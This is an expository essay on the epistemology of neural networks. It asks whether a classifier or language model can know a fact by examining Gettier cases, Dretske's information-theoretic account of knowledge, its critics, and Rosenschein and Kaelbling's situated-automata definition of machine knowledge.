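# When Does a Neural Network Know a Fact? Information, Reliability and the Evidence from Probes

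## What it means to ask whether a network knows a fact

Whether an artificial neural network can know a fact is a question for epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. Neural networks are computer systems that learn tasks from examples. Engineers and users readily say that such a system "knows" the capital of France. Whether this is literally true depends on what knowing is, and philosophers have several accounts of that. Some hold that knowing a fact means being in an internal state that carries information about the fact and was reliably caused by it, whether or not the knower could give any reasons. This account doesn't rule out machines, and it makes the question partly experimental, since researchers can record every number inside a network while it runs.

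### Knowledge and lucky guesses

Here, knowledge means knowing a fact, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia, rather than knowing a person or knowing how to ride a bicycle. Someone can know something only if it is true. Many people were sure in 2016 that Hillary Clinton would win the US presidential election, but none of them knew it, because she lost.

But a true belief can still fall short. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) has the case of William, who flips a coin and feels confident, on no particular basis, that it will land tails. It does land tails. William believed something true and didn't know it, because he was guessing. To keep guesses out, the traditional analysis adds a third condition to truth and belief. A person S knows that p if and only if

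1. p is true,
2. S believes that p, and
3. S is justified in believing that p.

Philosophers call this the justified-true-belief analysis. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) raised a serious problem for it with the following example. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without realising it. Smith's conclusion is true, and he believes it on good grounds, but he doesn't know it, because his evidence was about Jones and the conclusion is true because of facts about Smith himself.

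The case rests on two assumptions, and Gettier states both. One is that a person can be justified in believing something false, as Smith was about Jones getting the job. The other is that if you are justified in believing one thing and correctly deduce another from it, you are justified in believing the second thing too. Few philosophers have wanted to give up either assumption. Most have tried to repair the analysis, often by adding a fourth condition, but no analysis has won wide acceptance. A natural candidate for the fourth condition is that the belief must not rest on a falsehood, but the same kind of luck can occur in perception, without any inference. Suppose someone mistakes a perfect robot dog for a real one while a real dog sits hidden a few feet away. Their belief that there is a dog in the field is true, but only by luck.

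There may also be a weak sense of "know" that requires only true belief. If a teacher wonders how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, it seems enough to count the ones who answer "Vienna". Researchers who test language models often use the word in much the same way, and credit a model with a fact when it fills in the blank correctly. A good model plainly knows about Canberra by that standard. But the standard is too weak to settle much. William would count as knowing how the coin would land, and strictly speaking even this weak sense requires a belief, which a correctly filled blank doesn't establish.

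### Reasons, or the right tie to the fact

William's belief lacked a proper connection to the truth, and so did Smith's, in a subtler way. Philosophers disagree about whether the knower must be able to see that connection.

Internalists about knowledge say that it requires something internal to the knower. Laurence BonJour, who argued for this in 1980, held that a person knows only if good enough reasons are available to them on reflection. Externalists deny this. David Armstrong introduced the word "externalism" into the debate in 1973 for theories on which a belief can be knowledge without a justifying argument, as long as the right kind of natural relation connects it to the situation that makes it true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* collects the main proposals for this relation. Alvin Goldman proposed in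 1967 that the fact must be causally connected with the belief in the appropriate way. Robert Nozick required that the person's method would not have produced the belief if the belief had been false. Ruth Millikan and Alvin Plantinga required that the system that produced the belief was working in the surroundings it was designed for. Alston (1998), in *Internalism and externalism in epistemology*, points out that Nozick and Fred Dretske give accounts of knowledge that don't mention justification.

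The standard example is the chicken-sexer, a worker who reliably sorts male chicks from female ones with no idea how. An externalist can say that the sorter knows that a given chick is male. An internalist can answer that the sorter has no reasons and so has a talent but not knowledge, or that the sorter does have a reason, namely a long record of being right. The second answer makes the knowledge depend on the sorter having noticed that record, so a beginner with the same talent would not know the chick's sex.

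Internalists and externalists also have a separate dispute about justification. Someone can consistently hold that justification is internal and that knowledge doesn't require it. For neural networks, the dispute about knowledge is the one that matters. If knowing a fact requires reasons that the knower can reflect on, a network must have something like a point of view from which to reflect. If it requires the right relation to the fact, one can start by looking at how the network works and where its states came from.

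Philosophers don't usually include consciousness in either list of requirements. *Can AI Know?* (2024) points out that the traditional analysis doesn't require conscious experience, even when it is revised to handle Gettier cases. We must therefore either accept that an AI system with no experience might know things or change the analysis.

### What is inside a network

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers, each made of many small units. A unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple fixed function. With weights of 0.5 and −2 and incoming numbers of 6 and 1, the total is 0.5 × 6 − 2 × 1 = 1. The numbers the units produce are called activations, and they change with each input. The weights are set during training and stay fixed while the network is in use. In training, a program runs the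 network on an example, measures how far the output was from the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After millions or billions of examples, the network does the task well.

A language model is a network that learns to predict text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token given the tokens so far. Given "The capital of Australia is", the model turns each token into a list of numbers. At every layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the list for "is" comes to reflect "capital" and "Australia", and further units then transform each list. The last token's list at the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token. A good model gives "Canberra" a high probability and "banana" a very low one. To generate longer text, a program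 picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Most of the training consists of this kind of prediction on an enormous body of text, often trillions of words. Developers then turn the text predictor into a chatbot by training it further on sample conversations and on people's ratings of its answers. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), a study of how models recall facts, uses "The capital of Hungary is" as its example of a sentence that a model will probably complete correctly from memory. Such recall improves with model size and with how often the fact came up in training.

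Some critics think this description already answers the question. Murray Shanahan wrote in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because at bottom it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with how the system reaches it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans keep track of the truth about many things along the way. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the same mistake the "redescription fallacy". The reply shows that Shanahan's conclusion doesn't follow from the training goal, but it leaves open whether any given model tracks the truth.

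To find out whether a network knows a fact, researchers have to look inside it, and much of their evidence comes from probes. A probe is a small, separate classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true, from the network's activations alone. Herrmann and Levinstein compare probing to inferring from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim.

Asking a model questions does not reliably show what it has stored. *Before the Word* (2026) reviews work on information that is present inside a model but does not reach the output, including a 2025 finding by Gekhman and colleagues that a model can hold more facts than it expresses. The wording of a prompt can also affect the answer. If a prompt first states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland, models differ in whether they answer from the prompt or from what they learned in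 training.

### A bird and a capital city

Suppose a camera feeds pictures to an image classifier, a network that sorts pictures by what they show, and a bird lands in front of the camera. The camera's sensor turns light from the bird into numbers, which pass through the network's layers and produce a pattern of activations that leads to the label "bird". If the bird flies off, the next picture produces a different pattern. Training gave the classifier its general ability to respond to birds, but no information about this particular bird. The information that a bird is there now comes through the camera, which makes the case much like perception.

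Suppose someone types "The capital of Australia is" and a language model completes the sentence with "Canberra". The prompt triggers the model's activations, and the fact influences them only through earlier training. Australia has its capital in Canberra, people wrote this down in encyclopedias, news reports and quiz books, developers trained the model on their text, and the training changed its weights. Millière and Buckner consider a causal link of this kind indirect but arguably real. The link doesn't update when the world changes. If Australia moved its government to Perth tomorrow, the model would still complete the sentence with "Canberra" until somebody retrained it or put the news in the prompt.

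The human likeness here is memory of what other people have said. Philosophers call such telling testimony, and they don't restrict the word to courtrooms: as Communications of the ACM explains, it covers anything one person tells another, in speech or in writing. Most people who know that Canberra is the capital have never checked. A teacher or an atlas told them, and they have forgotten which. *How do LLMs give truthful answers?* describes a model's immediate answers in similar terms, as typically resting on the answers that people gave in the training documents and not on any weighing of evidence. (Answers that a model reaches by writing out its reasoning first are more likely to depend on that reasoning.)

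The comparison between a model and a pupil has limits. A pupil usually hears that Canberra is the capital of Australia from someone who is trying to tell the truth. A model's training text mixes encyclopedias with novels, jokes and confident claims that the capital is Sydney, and in the first phase of training the model does better by predicting all of it, true or not. A person also still knows the capital while asleep. If a model knows this too, the nearest counterpart to that lasting knowledge is in its weights, which are there whether or not the model is running. A probe reads activations, so it can detect the fact only when an input leads the model to represent it there.

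### Whose knowledge is in question

When a chatbot correctly tells a user that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the network might know this fact, the user who trusts the answer might know it, and a researcher who studies the network might know what is happening inside it. Discussions of AI often fail to distinguish these three possibilities.

Whether a network knows a fact is a separate question from whether its users can learn that fact from it. People learn the temperature from thermometers without concluding that thermometers know it. *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (Beisbart, 2026) is mostly about whether users are justified in basing beliefs on the output of AI systems, and whether they can claim knowledge on that basis. One example is AlphaFold 2, which has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, a high fraction of them very accurately. Given that record,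 a biologist seems justified in believing its next prediction. The justification comes from the record and would be just as good if AlphaFold 2 knew nothing about proteins. Conversely, a network might know a fact while a user who reads it in the output does not, because that user believes whatever appears on a screen, from any source.

It's also possible to judge a network's answers without deciding whether the network itself can know anything. *The Polite Liar* (2025) denies that language models have beliefs but still assesses their outputs as claims to knowledge. By that standard, a model's statement that a parcel will arrive on Tuesday is unjustified if the model has no access to tracking data, whatever its weights contain.

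Herrmann and Levinstein note that researchers have perfect access to a network at the lowest level, down to each weight, but that how it reaches its answers remains opaque. A researcher can therefore have a complete record of the activations without knowing what they represent. A successful probe first of all improves the researcher's knowledge. Concluding that the network also knows something takes further argument, which requires a standard for what the network would have to be like to know it.

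### The conditions

The standard in question is for knowing that something is so. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, starts from a similar example, Paris as the capital of France, and argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge. That is a different notion, which has to do with the causal structure that explains a system's performance. For knowledge of a fact, truth is common ground, and philosophers have proposed further conditions in various combinations:

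- Information: given the internal state and the background circumstances, the fact is certain, and without the state it would not have been.
- Causation: the fact helped to bring the state about, directly or through a chain of intermediaries such as written text.
- Reliability: the process that produced the state tends to get things right, or would not have produced this state had the fact been otherwise.
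- Function: selection, learning or design gave the state the job of indicating this fact, so that the state can be in error.
- Control of behaviour: the state makes a difference to what the system does, in a way that fits what the state is about.
- Belief: the state represents the fact as being so and helps to guide the system, and on the internalist view the system needs reasons for it as well.

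## Dretske's account of information

The information condition comes mainly from the American philosopher Fred Dretske's 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. He summarised the theory for psychologists and brain scientists in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983). He thought that a person who sees a half-full bottle of wine in good light knows there is wine left, and needs no reasons or evidence. He also wanted to allow that a frog or a dog might know things. So he proposed that knowledge is belief caused by information. For this to explain anything, he had to say what information is without assuming a mind that interprets it.

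### From averages to single signals

Dretske started from the mathematical theory of communication, which Claude Shannon published in 1948. In this theory, an event produces more information the more possibilities it rules out. A throw of a fair die reduces six equally likely possibilities to one, and so produces about 2.6 bits (log2 6). A toss of a fair coin produces 1 bit (log2 2).

Engineers mostly want to know how much information gets from one place to another. Shannon measured this with mutual information, the average amount by which a signal reduces uncertainty about its source. Suppose half of all pictures show a bird, and a classifier correctly labels 95% of the pictures with birds and 95% of those without. Before seeing the label, we have 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a picture shows a bird. Afterwards we have about 0.29 bits on average, so the mutual information is about 0.71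 bits.

Mutual information describes the whole arrangement of pictures and labels. Dretske pointed out that it can't reveal what any one signal means, because content can't be averaged. One can average the amounts of information carried by the news that a man's grandmother had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married, but not the contents of the two messages. Similarly, a classifier that labels every bird "no bird" and every empty branch "bird" has a full bit of mutual information, the same as a perfect classifier. To find out what a particular label indicates, one has to look at the probabilities used to calculate the average.

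### The definition

On Dretske's definition, a signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1.

Here s is a particular thing at the source, such as the branch in front of the camera, and F is a property it might have, such as having a bird on it. The signal r can be any event or state, including a gauge reading or a pattern of activations. The vertical bar means "given", and k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if the probability that there is petrol, given the reading, is 1.

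Dretske includes the background knowledge k because the same signal can carry more information for one person than for another. In his example, a chess player learns that the opponent's knight is not on a certain square. If the player already knows that the knight could have moved to only one other square, the signal also carries the information that the knight is there. Without that knowledge, the player learns only that the knight is not on the first square.

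Because the probability given k alone must be less than 1, a signal can carry only information that k does not already make certain. No signal carries the information that 7 is a prime number, since that was already certain. The requirement has an odd consequence, which Jäger (2004) illustrates in *Skepticism, Information, and Closure* with a visitor called Jenny. If you have already seen her approaching, the sound of her voice a moment later does not carry, for you, the information that she is there.

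Information in this sense is always true. A signal can't carry the information that there's a bird on the branch unless there is one, and Dretske compares false information to a decoy duck, which isn't a kind of duck. He explains false belief separately, by what an internal state came to indicate through learning. A signal also has more than one content. A signal that carries the information that something is a square also carries the information that it's a rectangle.

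### Why nothing less than certainty will do

A probability of 1 is a very strict standard, and Dretske gives three arguments for it, one of which is about conjunctions. Suppose we required only 0.9, and a signal gave "s is F" and "s is G" a probability of 0.91 each. If the two are independent, the probability of both is 0.91 × 0.91, or about 0.83. The signal would then carry the information that s is F and the information that s is G, but not the information that s is both.

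Another argument is about copying. Dretske accepts what he calls the xerox principle: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. Without it, information couldn't travel along a chain. But the principle fails if the standard is any probability below 1. Suppose a yes-or-no message passes through a series of links, each of which flips it 5% of the time. After one link the message is right 95% of the time. After two it is right if both links worked or both failed, which gives 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. After three it is right about 86% of the time, which is below a standard of 0.9 even though each link meets that standard on its own. After ten it is right about 67% of the time.

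The fact about Canberra reached the language model's weights through a chain like this. The model had many sources, which helps. If three independent sources are each right 95% of the time, a majority of them is right about 99.3% of the time. But that probability is still below 1, and web pages that copy from one another aren't independent.

The remaining argument appeals directly to knowledge. Someone draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones. Dretske thinks you clearly don't know, just from this, that the ball is red, so he sees no reason to say that you have the information that it is red. The verdict would be the same for a bag of 999 red balls and one white one, which suggests that there is no good place to put a threshold below 1.

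### Coincidence and stable background

For Dretske, one thing carries information about another only if it depends lawfully on it, in a way that would still hold if circumstances were somewhat different. Coincidental agreement is not enough. Suppose the thermometer in his room reads 72°F, his room is at 72°F, and yours happens to be too. The thermometer carries information only about his room, because it wouldn't have given that reading unless his room had been at that temperature.

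Dretske's book has a similar case about measles. All of Herman's children have measles, by pure coincidence, and Alice is one of his children. Her being his child doesn't carry the information that she has measles. *Nomic dependencies & contrary-to-fact conditionals* stresses that the relevant probability is that of Alice having measles given only that she is Herman's child. If we also condition on her having measles, the probability is trivially 1.

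Dretske holds that talk of information always treats some circumstances as fixed. He calls these channel conditions and counts possible changes in them as having probability 0. This is his reply to the sceptic who says that no signal ever meets the standard, because a thermometer can break or a prankster can tamper with it. If every logical possibility counted, everything would be noise and nobody could communicate anything, just as no refrigerator would ever be empty if we counted the dust and air molecules inside it.

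Epistemologists draw the same distinction when they separate relevant alternatives, which a person must be able to rule out to know something, from alternatives the person can ignore. Suppose you see Jimmy come through the door, but he has an identical twin, Johnny, who also lives there and rarely comes home this early. As long as it could be Johnny, you can't know by looking that it's Jimmy, even if Johnny is unlikely. If Jimmy has no twin, you can ignore the mere possibility of a perfect double.

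Dretske admits that the choice of what counts as relevant is partly arbitrary or pragmatic. He argues that our ordinary concept of knowledge has the same feature, so an analysis of it should too. That seems fair as a description of how people talk, but it means that we can't use the definition to decide whether something is known until somebody has fixed the channel conditions. Much of the argument about knowledge then becomes an argument about how to fix them.

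### Gettier cases and lotteries

This strictness gives Dretske a simple treatment of Gettier's problem. Smith reasoned from a justified but false belief that Jones would get the job, which he based on the president's assurance. On Dretske's account, information cannot be false, so the assurance did not carry the information that Jones would get the job.

Dretske's account also covers perceptual beliefs that are true by luck. *Dretske's Account of Knowledge Against Some Epistemological Cases* applies it to a man who mistakes a dog in a field for a sheep while a real sheep stands there out of sight. What he sees would look the same if the sheep were gone, so it doesn't carry the information that there is a sheep in the field. A stopped clock that happens to show the right time falls even further short of carrying the information that it is that time. *Some Offhand Commentary on Fred Dretske's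 Knowledge and the Flow of Information* puts the probability that it is 6:30 pm, given that a stopped clock reads 6:30 pm, at 1 in 1,440, because there are 1,440 minutes in a day.

Dretske's account also handles lotteries well. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, you can be justifiably very confident before the draw that your ticket will lose, and for 999,999 of the tickets that belief is true. Yet people hesitate to say that you know it. Dretske can explain this hesitation, because on his account you don't have the information that you'll lose when the probability of losing is 0.999999 rather than 1.

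The lottery also shows how much Dretske's account depends on the channel conditions. Suppose a newspaper misprints one winning number in ten thousand. Someone who reads that ticket 523,118 won is a hundred times more likely to be wrong than someone who expects a single ticket to lose. Most people would still say that the reader knows which ticket won. Dretske can agree only if the newspaper's accuracy counts as a channel condition and the outcome of the draw does not, and it's hard to justify treating them differently without already having a view about who knows what.

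Some critics think this difficulty can't be overcome. Vogel (1999), in *The New Relevant Alternatives Theory*, argues that the relevant-alternatives approach, as it then stood, fails both as an answer to scepticism and as a positive account of what people know. *Knowledge and the regularity theory of information* (1990) concludes that Dretske's theory seems impossible to tighten without bringing back some theory of justification, the notion he had set out to avoid.

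### Partial information

The philosopher Patrick Suppes (1983) argues against the demand for certainty in *Probability and information*, using everyday examples of information that falls short of it. In one, he phones his lawyer, who is on holiday, and the office has information about the lawyer's travel plans. Suppes can conclude from it only that the lawyer is almost certainly somewhere on the East Coast.

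In a review, Barry Loewer illustrated Dretske's definition with a Geiger counter. Its click carries the information that a radioactive source emitted an alpha ray if the probability of the ray, given the click, is 1. Suppes replied that no counter in a complicated real experiment is 100% efficient. Experimenters expect some false alarms and some misses, and it would be absurd to say that they learn nothing. Dretske had also written that an attendant who consults a boiler's gauge knows the pressure. Suppes thought the attendant could know at most what the gauge reads, since physicists have long reported measurements with a margin of error. Giving a range of pressures doesn't fully solve the problem, because if errors follow the usual bell curve, no finite range has a probability of exactly 1.

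Suppes also has answers on conjunction and copying. In standard probability theory, two fairly safe claims can make a less safe conjunction, and people do become more doubtful of a conclusion that needs many premises. Real copies contain mistakes, so information is lost along a chain of them. If yes and no are equally likely at the start, the mutual information in the ten-link chain falls from about 0.71 bits after one link to about 0.09 bits after ten.

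These replies show that "information" has a legitimate sense in which it comes in degrees, but they don't address the bag of balls example. Suppes accepts that information may support beliefs that fall short of knowledge, whereas Dretske wanted it to make the difference between knowing and not knowing. In *The Pragmatic Dimension of Knowledge*, an essay from the same year as his book, Dretske held that knowing that something is so is not a matter of degree. If that's right, something has to determine whether a given degree of information is enough for knowledge.

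Scarantino gives the most developed graded account in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* (2015). He argues that Dretske's standard rules out most of the signals that animals and people use, even if we grant the channel conditions. Perhaps we can assume that a doorbell's wires are intact, but children sometimes ring the bell and run away, so the probability that a visitor is at the door, given the ring, is below 1.

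Scarantino separates two things that Dretske's definition runs together. A signal carries incremental information about a state of affairs if it changes the probability of that state, up or down, relative to some background data. Its overall support for the state is simply how probable the state is once the signal has arrived. Dretske required an increase and also overall support of 1. Scarantino measures the increment by

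log2 [ P(s is F | r) / P(s is F) ].

Suppose birds appear in 20% of a camera's pictures, and in 95% of those that produce a certain activation pattern. The pattern then carries log2 (0.95 / 0.2), or about 2.2 bits, about there being a bird. If an alarm call raises the probability of an eagle from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, it carries log2 20, or about 4.3 bits. That is more than the pattern carries, even though there's still a 98% chance that no eagle is present. Shannon's mutual information is the average of these individual amounts, so this measure applies to single signals but stays within his theory. Dretske had also tried to devise a measure for single signals, but Scarantino points out that part of it was still an average over everything that might have happened at the source.

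A monkey does well to run for cover when there is a 1-in-50 chance of an eagle, and graded information can explain why it runs. But the monkey doesn't know that there is an eagle, and the call can raise the probability of an eagle when there isn't one. Scarantino drops the requirement that information be enough for knowledge. To explain knowledge, his account needs an added condition on overall support, which brings back the problem of the bag of balls. Dretske's later essay *Epistemology and Information* still describes information as something without which one remains ignorant.

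### What kind of probability?

Loewer also questioned whether any standard interpretation of probability fits the definition. *Some Offhand Commentary on Fred Dretske's Knowledge and the Flow of Information* lists the candidates in Dretske's book as degree of rational expectation, long-run frequency, and propensity, meaning the strength of a physical set-up's tendency to produce an outcome. Dretske assumed an objective interpretation without arguing for it.

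Each of these interpretations of probability has a problem. Rational expectation depends on somebody's evidence, but Dretske wanted information to have existed before anybody did. A long-run frequency of 1 is compatible with error. If a classifier is wrong only on pictures 10, 100, 1,000 and so on forever, the proportion of correct labels still approaches 1. Propensities run from causes to effects, and the bird was on the branch before the activations occurred, so the activations have no tendency to put it there. Canberra is a harder case because Australia chose the site of its capital more than a century ago, so on one natural reading the chance that it did so is now 1. The fact would then be certain without any signal, and nothing in a language model could carry information about it.

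In a passage Scarantino quotes from the 1981 book, Dretske answers that a probability of 1 stands for a lawful regularity, meaning that the laws of nature prevent the signal from occurring when s is not F. That restores the tie to truth. Scarantino objects that it makes the standard even harder to meet, since laws are supposed to hold everywhere and make no reference to particular things. By 1988 Dretske had relaxed the requirement to accept any condition, lawful or not, that explains why the correlation persists. This matters for neural networks because no law of nature links a certain pattern of activations to birds, but optics and the classifier's training together explain why the two occur together. The correlation must still be perfect.

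Critics have also objected that the background k seems to make the account circular, because knowledge is belief caused by information, and information depends on what the receiver already knows. Dretske answered that we can apply the definition again to each piece of background knowledge until we reach information that needs no background. According to Scarantino, nobody seems to have worked out how to do this.

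In 2006, Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin proposed an account of information that uses neither probability nor the receiver's knowledge. *Problems with An Objective Counterfactual Theory of Information* gives their central definition, on which x's being F carries information about y's being G if and only if, had y not been G, x would not have been F. They add that this conditional must not count as true merely because y could not have failed to be G. A classifier that makes a few errors may well meet this condition, because if there had been no bird, the branch would have been empty, and the classifier gets empty branches right.

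Counterfactuals don't behave as information should, because they can hold for each link in a chain without holding for the whole chain. Suppose a battery-powered camera watches a mains-powered lamp, and a classifier displays the word "lit". If the lamp were out, that would be because someone had switched it off, and the word would disappear. If the mains failed, the lamp would go out. By the counterfactual test, then, the word carries information about the lamp, and the lamp carries information about the mains. But suppose a power cut would also freeze the camera's last picture. The word would then stay on the screen if the mains failed, so it carries no information about the mains. On Dretske's definition, the link between the word and the lamp already fails, because a frozen picture can leave the word on display when the lamp is out.

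Hilmi Demir found that, on the counterfactual definition, a signal can carry the information that a conjunction is true without carrying the information that each part is. The activation pattern carries the information that there is a bird on the branch and the Moon exists, because the conjunction would most easily be false if the bird had flown away, and then the pattern would not have occurred. But the pattern doesn't carry the information that the Moon exists. Scarantino objected that the counterfactual test denies information to signals that plainly carry it. If children would have rung the bell had the visitor not come, the ring fails the test, even though it greatly raises the probability that a visitor has come.

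### Closure

Dretske is also well known for rejecting closure, which most philosophers accept, and Jäger argued that this conflicts with Dretske's definition of information. In Jäger's version, closure is the principle that if someone knows that p, knows that p entails q, and believes q on that basis, then they know that q. Suppose you know that an animal at the zoo is a zebra. If you also know that a zebra can't be a mule painted with stripes, and you conclude that the animal isn't a painted mule, then by closure you know that it isn't. Dretske thought that you can see that there are cookies in a jar but cannot see that there is a material world, although the first entails the second. Rejecting closure let him say that people know ordinary things while granting the sceptic that they can't know they aren't being radically deceived.

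The argument takes a few steps. Let e be "this is a zebra" and let not-h be "this is not a painted mule".

1. The signal r carries the information that e, so P(e | r, k) = 1.
2. e entails not-h, so P(not-h | r, k) = 1.
3. Dretske takes sceptical possibilities seriously, so P(not-h | k) < 1.
4. Therefore r carries the information that not-h.

If you then come to believe not-h, that the animal isn't a painted mule, because you believe e, the signal has helped to cause that belief too, so by Dretske's account you know not-h. The same reasoning would let you learn by looking that there is a material world. Jäger concluded that Dretske must either accept scepticism or give up his theory of information. He reported that Dretske had accepted the argument in correspondence but hoped to repair the theory.

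Baumann (2006), in *Information, Closure, and Knowledge*, rejects step 3. A sceptical hypothesis can have zero probability of being true even if people cannot know that it is false, because they may just be unable to find out. More importantly, k consists of ordinary facts about the world, which already entail that there is a material world. So P(not-h | k) is 1 before the signal arrives. The signal cannot raise that probability, so it carries the information that e without carrying the information that not-h. Nicholas Shackel, in *Shutting Dretske's door*, also finds Jäger's derivation invalid.

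Dretske accepted that his two defenders were technically right but said that this gave him little help against the sceptic. He preferred to deny that a fact always carries the information that its consequences hold. On his view, a channel condition produces no information for a signal to carry. This version suits a simple network better than Baumann's does, because a bird classifier may have no background knowledge. Its activations could carry the information that there's a bird in front of the camera without carrying the information that nobody has replaced the live feed with a recording. The feed being live is one of the channel conditions that let the activations carry information about the bird.

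### A network that makes mistakes

Every useful image classifier gets some pictures wrong. Suppose 1,000 pictures produce the activation pattern that leads to the label "bird", and 50 of them show no bird. The probability of a bird, given the pattern, is then about 0.95. On Dretske's definition, the pattern does not carry the information that there is a bird. This is true even in the 950 correct cases, because the pattern is the same for all 1,000 pictures.

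The solution is to show that the errors occur only when a channel condition fails. Suppose 40 of the 50 pictures were taken in thick fog. "Clear air" is a reasonable condition for a camera, much like the temperature range in a voltmeter's manual, and one can check for fog without knowing whether the label was right. But if the camera stands in a valley where fog is common, fog becomes more like Johnny, a possibility that the classifier has to be able to rule out.

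One could also choose a narrower signal. If the pattern varies in strength and all the errors occur when it is weak, the strong pattern might carry the information even though the label doesn't. Testing can support this but can't establish it, because even after 3,000 independent trials with no errors, the true error rate could still be one in a thousand. A claim that the probability is 1 needs an explanation of why errors can't happen under the stated conditions.

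For the language model, the signal is the state that the prompt about Australia produces. The question is whether this state could have arisen if Canberra were not the capital, so mistakes about other capitals don't automatically count against it. Two possible channel conditions are that the many texts about Australia were not all wrong together and that the country hasn't moved its capital since the model was trained. One can state both without first checking the model's answer. It's less clear that either condition is stable enough to take for granted for a small country if the model saw only a few pages about it.

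Suppose the remaining ten bird pictures, which had nothing to do with fog, have nothing in common that anyone can identify. Suppes said this kind of unsystematic error would always remain. Adding the condition that the classifier gets the picture right doesn't help, because by that standard William would also have had information about how his coin would land whenever he guessed correctly. Unless someone finds an independent reason to set those ten pictures aside, the pattern carries no information, in Dretske's sense, that there is a bird on the branch, even on a clear day with a bird in full view.

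## Knowledge as a match between a machine's state and its surroundings

In the mid-1980s, computer scientists working on robots arrived at an account of knowledge much like Dretske's, but without probabilities. They said a machine knows a fact if the fact holds in every possible situation in which the machine is in its present state, whereas Dretske required the fact to be certain given a signal. Their account avoids the dispute about which kind of probability Dretske meant, and it's simple enough that we can prove its consequences.

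### Sentences in memory

*Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics* (Rosenschein, 1985) describes how most AI researchers at the time thought of a machine's knowledge, as a stock of sentences. On this view, a machine knows a fact if its state contains a sentence of a formal language that expresses the fact, or if such a sentence follows from others it contains by the rules of a suitable logic. A program that contains "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Every capital is a city" would therefore also know that Canberra is a city.

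Rosenschein thought this conception of machine knowledge was too narrow. It was also impractical for robots, because a robot that must deduce what is true from a database, and correct the database whenever something moves, easily falls behind events. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990), in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, say this approach is often too demanding to be practical. Many simple devices, such as thermostats, keep track of their surroundings without containing any sentences. So do neural networks, whose weights and activations are numbers. If knowledge had to consist of sentences in a formal language, a network that named every capital correctly might not know any of them.

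### The definition

Rosenschein's alternative is called the situated-automata approach. An automaton is a machine that moves between internal states, and "situated" means that we look at those states together with the machine's surroundings. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, apply it to machines built from simple electronic parts. The definition is:

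A machine in state v knows that p if and only if p is true in every possible situation where the machine is in state v.

A situation here is a complete state of the world at one moment, including the state of the machine. A situation is possible if it is consistent with the laws of nature and any other constraints the designer assumes. M(v) is the set of possible situations in which the machine is in state v. A machine in state v knows p if p is true in every situation in M(v).

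Suppose a very simple bird detector has two states, on and off, and its camera doesn't work in the dark. There are four possible situations:

| Situation | Time | Branch | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | bird | on |
| 2 | day | empty | off |
| 3 | night | bird | off |
| 4 | night | empty | off |

When the detector is on, only situation 1 is possible, so it knows that there is a bird and that it is day. When it is off, it could be in situation 2, 3 or 4. There is a bird in only one of these, so the detector doesn't know whether there is a bird. It doesn't know whether it is day or night either. It does know that it isn't daytime with a bird on the branch, because that combination occurs only in situation 1.

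If we add a light meter that reads "bright" by day and "dark" by night, the meter by itself knows nothing about birds. But "off" and "bright" occur together only in situation 2, so the two parts together know that the branch is empty, which neither knows alone. Rosenschein and Kaelbling prove that a pair of parts always knows at least as much as each part does, because a situation is compatible with the pair's combined state exactly when it is compatible with the state of each part. In the same way, a layer of a neural network can know something that none of its units knows.

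Rosenschein and Kaelbling used the definition to build machines. *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, a short 1994 summary of their approach, gives an example about rain. A programmer tells the design software that it is raining whenever a certain input bit is on, that the ground is wet whenever it rains, and that wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out. The programmer then asks for an output bit that is on only when the ground is wet. The software does all the logical reasoning in advance and produces a small circuit. Under the definition, the circuit knows that the ground is wet when its output bit is on, even though it contains no sentences about rain.

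### What follows from the definition

Anything a machine knows is true, because the actual situation is one of those in M(v), and whatever holds in all of them holds in the actual one. This assumes that the designer's list of possible situations includes the actual one. If somebody puts a plastic bird on the branch by day and the detector turns on, the table above gives the wrong answer, because it has no row for plastic birds.

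A machine also knows everything that follows from what it knows. If p holds throughout M(v), and "if p then q" does too, then q holds throughout M(v). Dretske rejected this principle, called closure, but it follows directly from the definition here. The definition also lacks his requirement that the fact be uncertain beforehand, so the detector knows the millionth digit of pi in either state, because mathematical truths hold in every situation. If the list has no plastic birds on it, the detector also knows that there isn't a plastic bird on the branch. Dretske would have treated the absence of plastic birds as a channel condition, about which the signal carries no information.

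Finally, a machine that knows something knows that it knows it. What the detector knows depends only on its state. If it knows p in state v, then it knows p in every situation in M(v), and so it knows that it knows p. By the same argument, when it doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't. These properties together make up a standard system of logic called S5. The detector knows that it knows without reflecting, since it has only two states and nothing in it represents its own knowledge.

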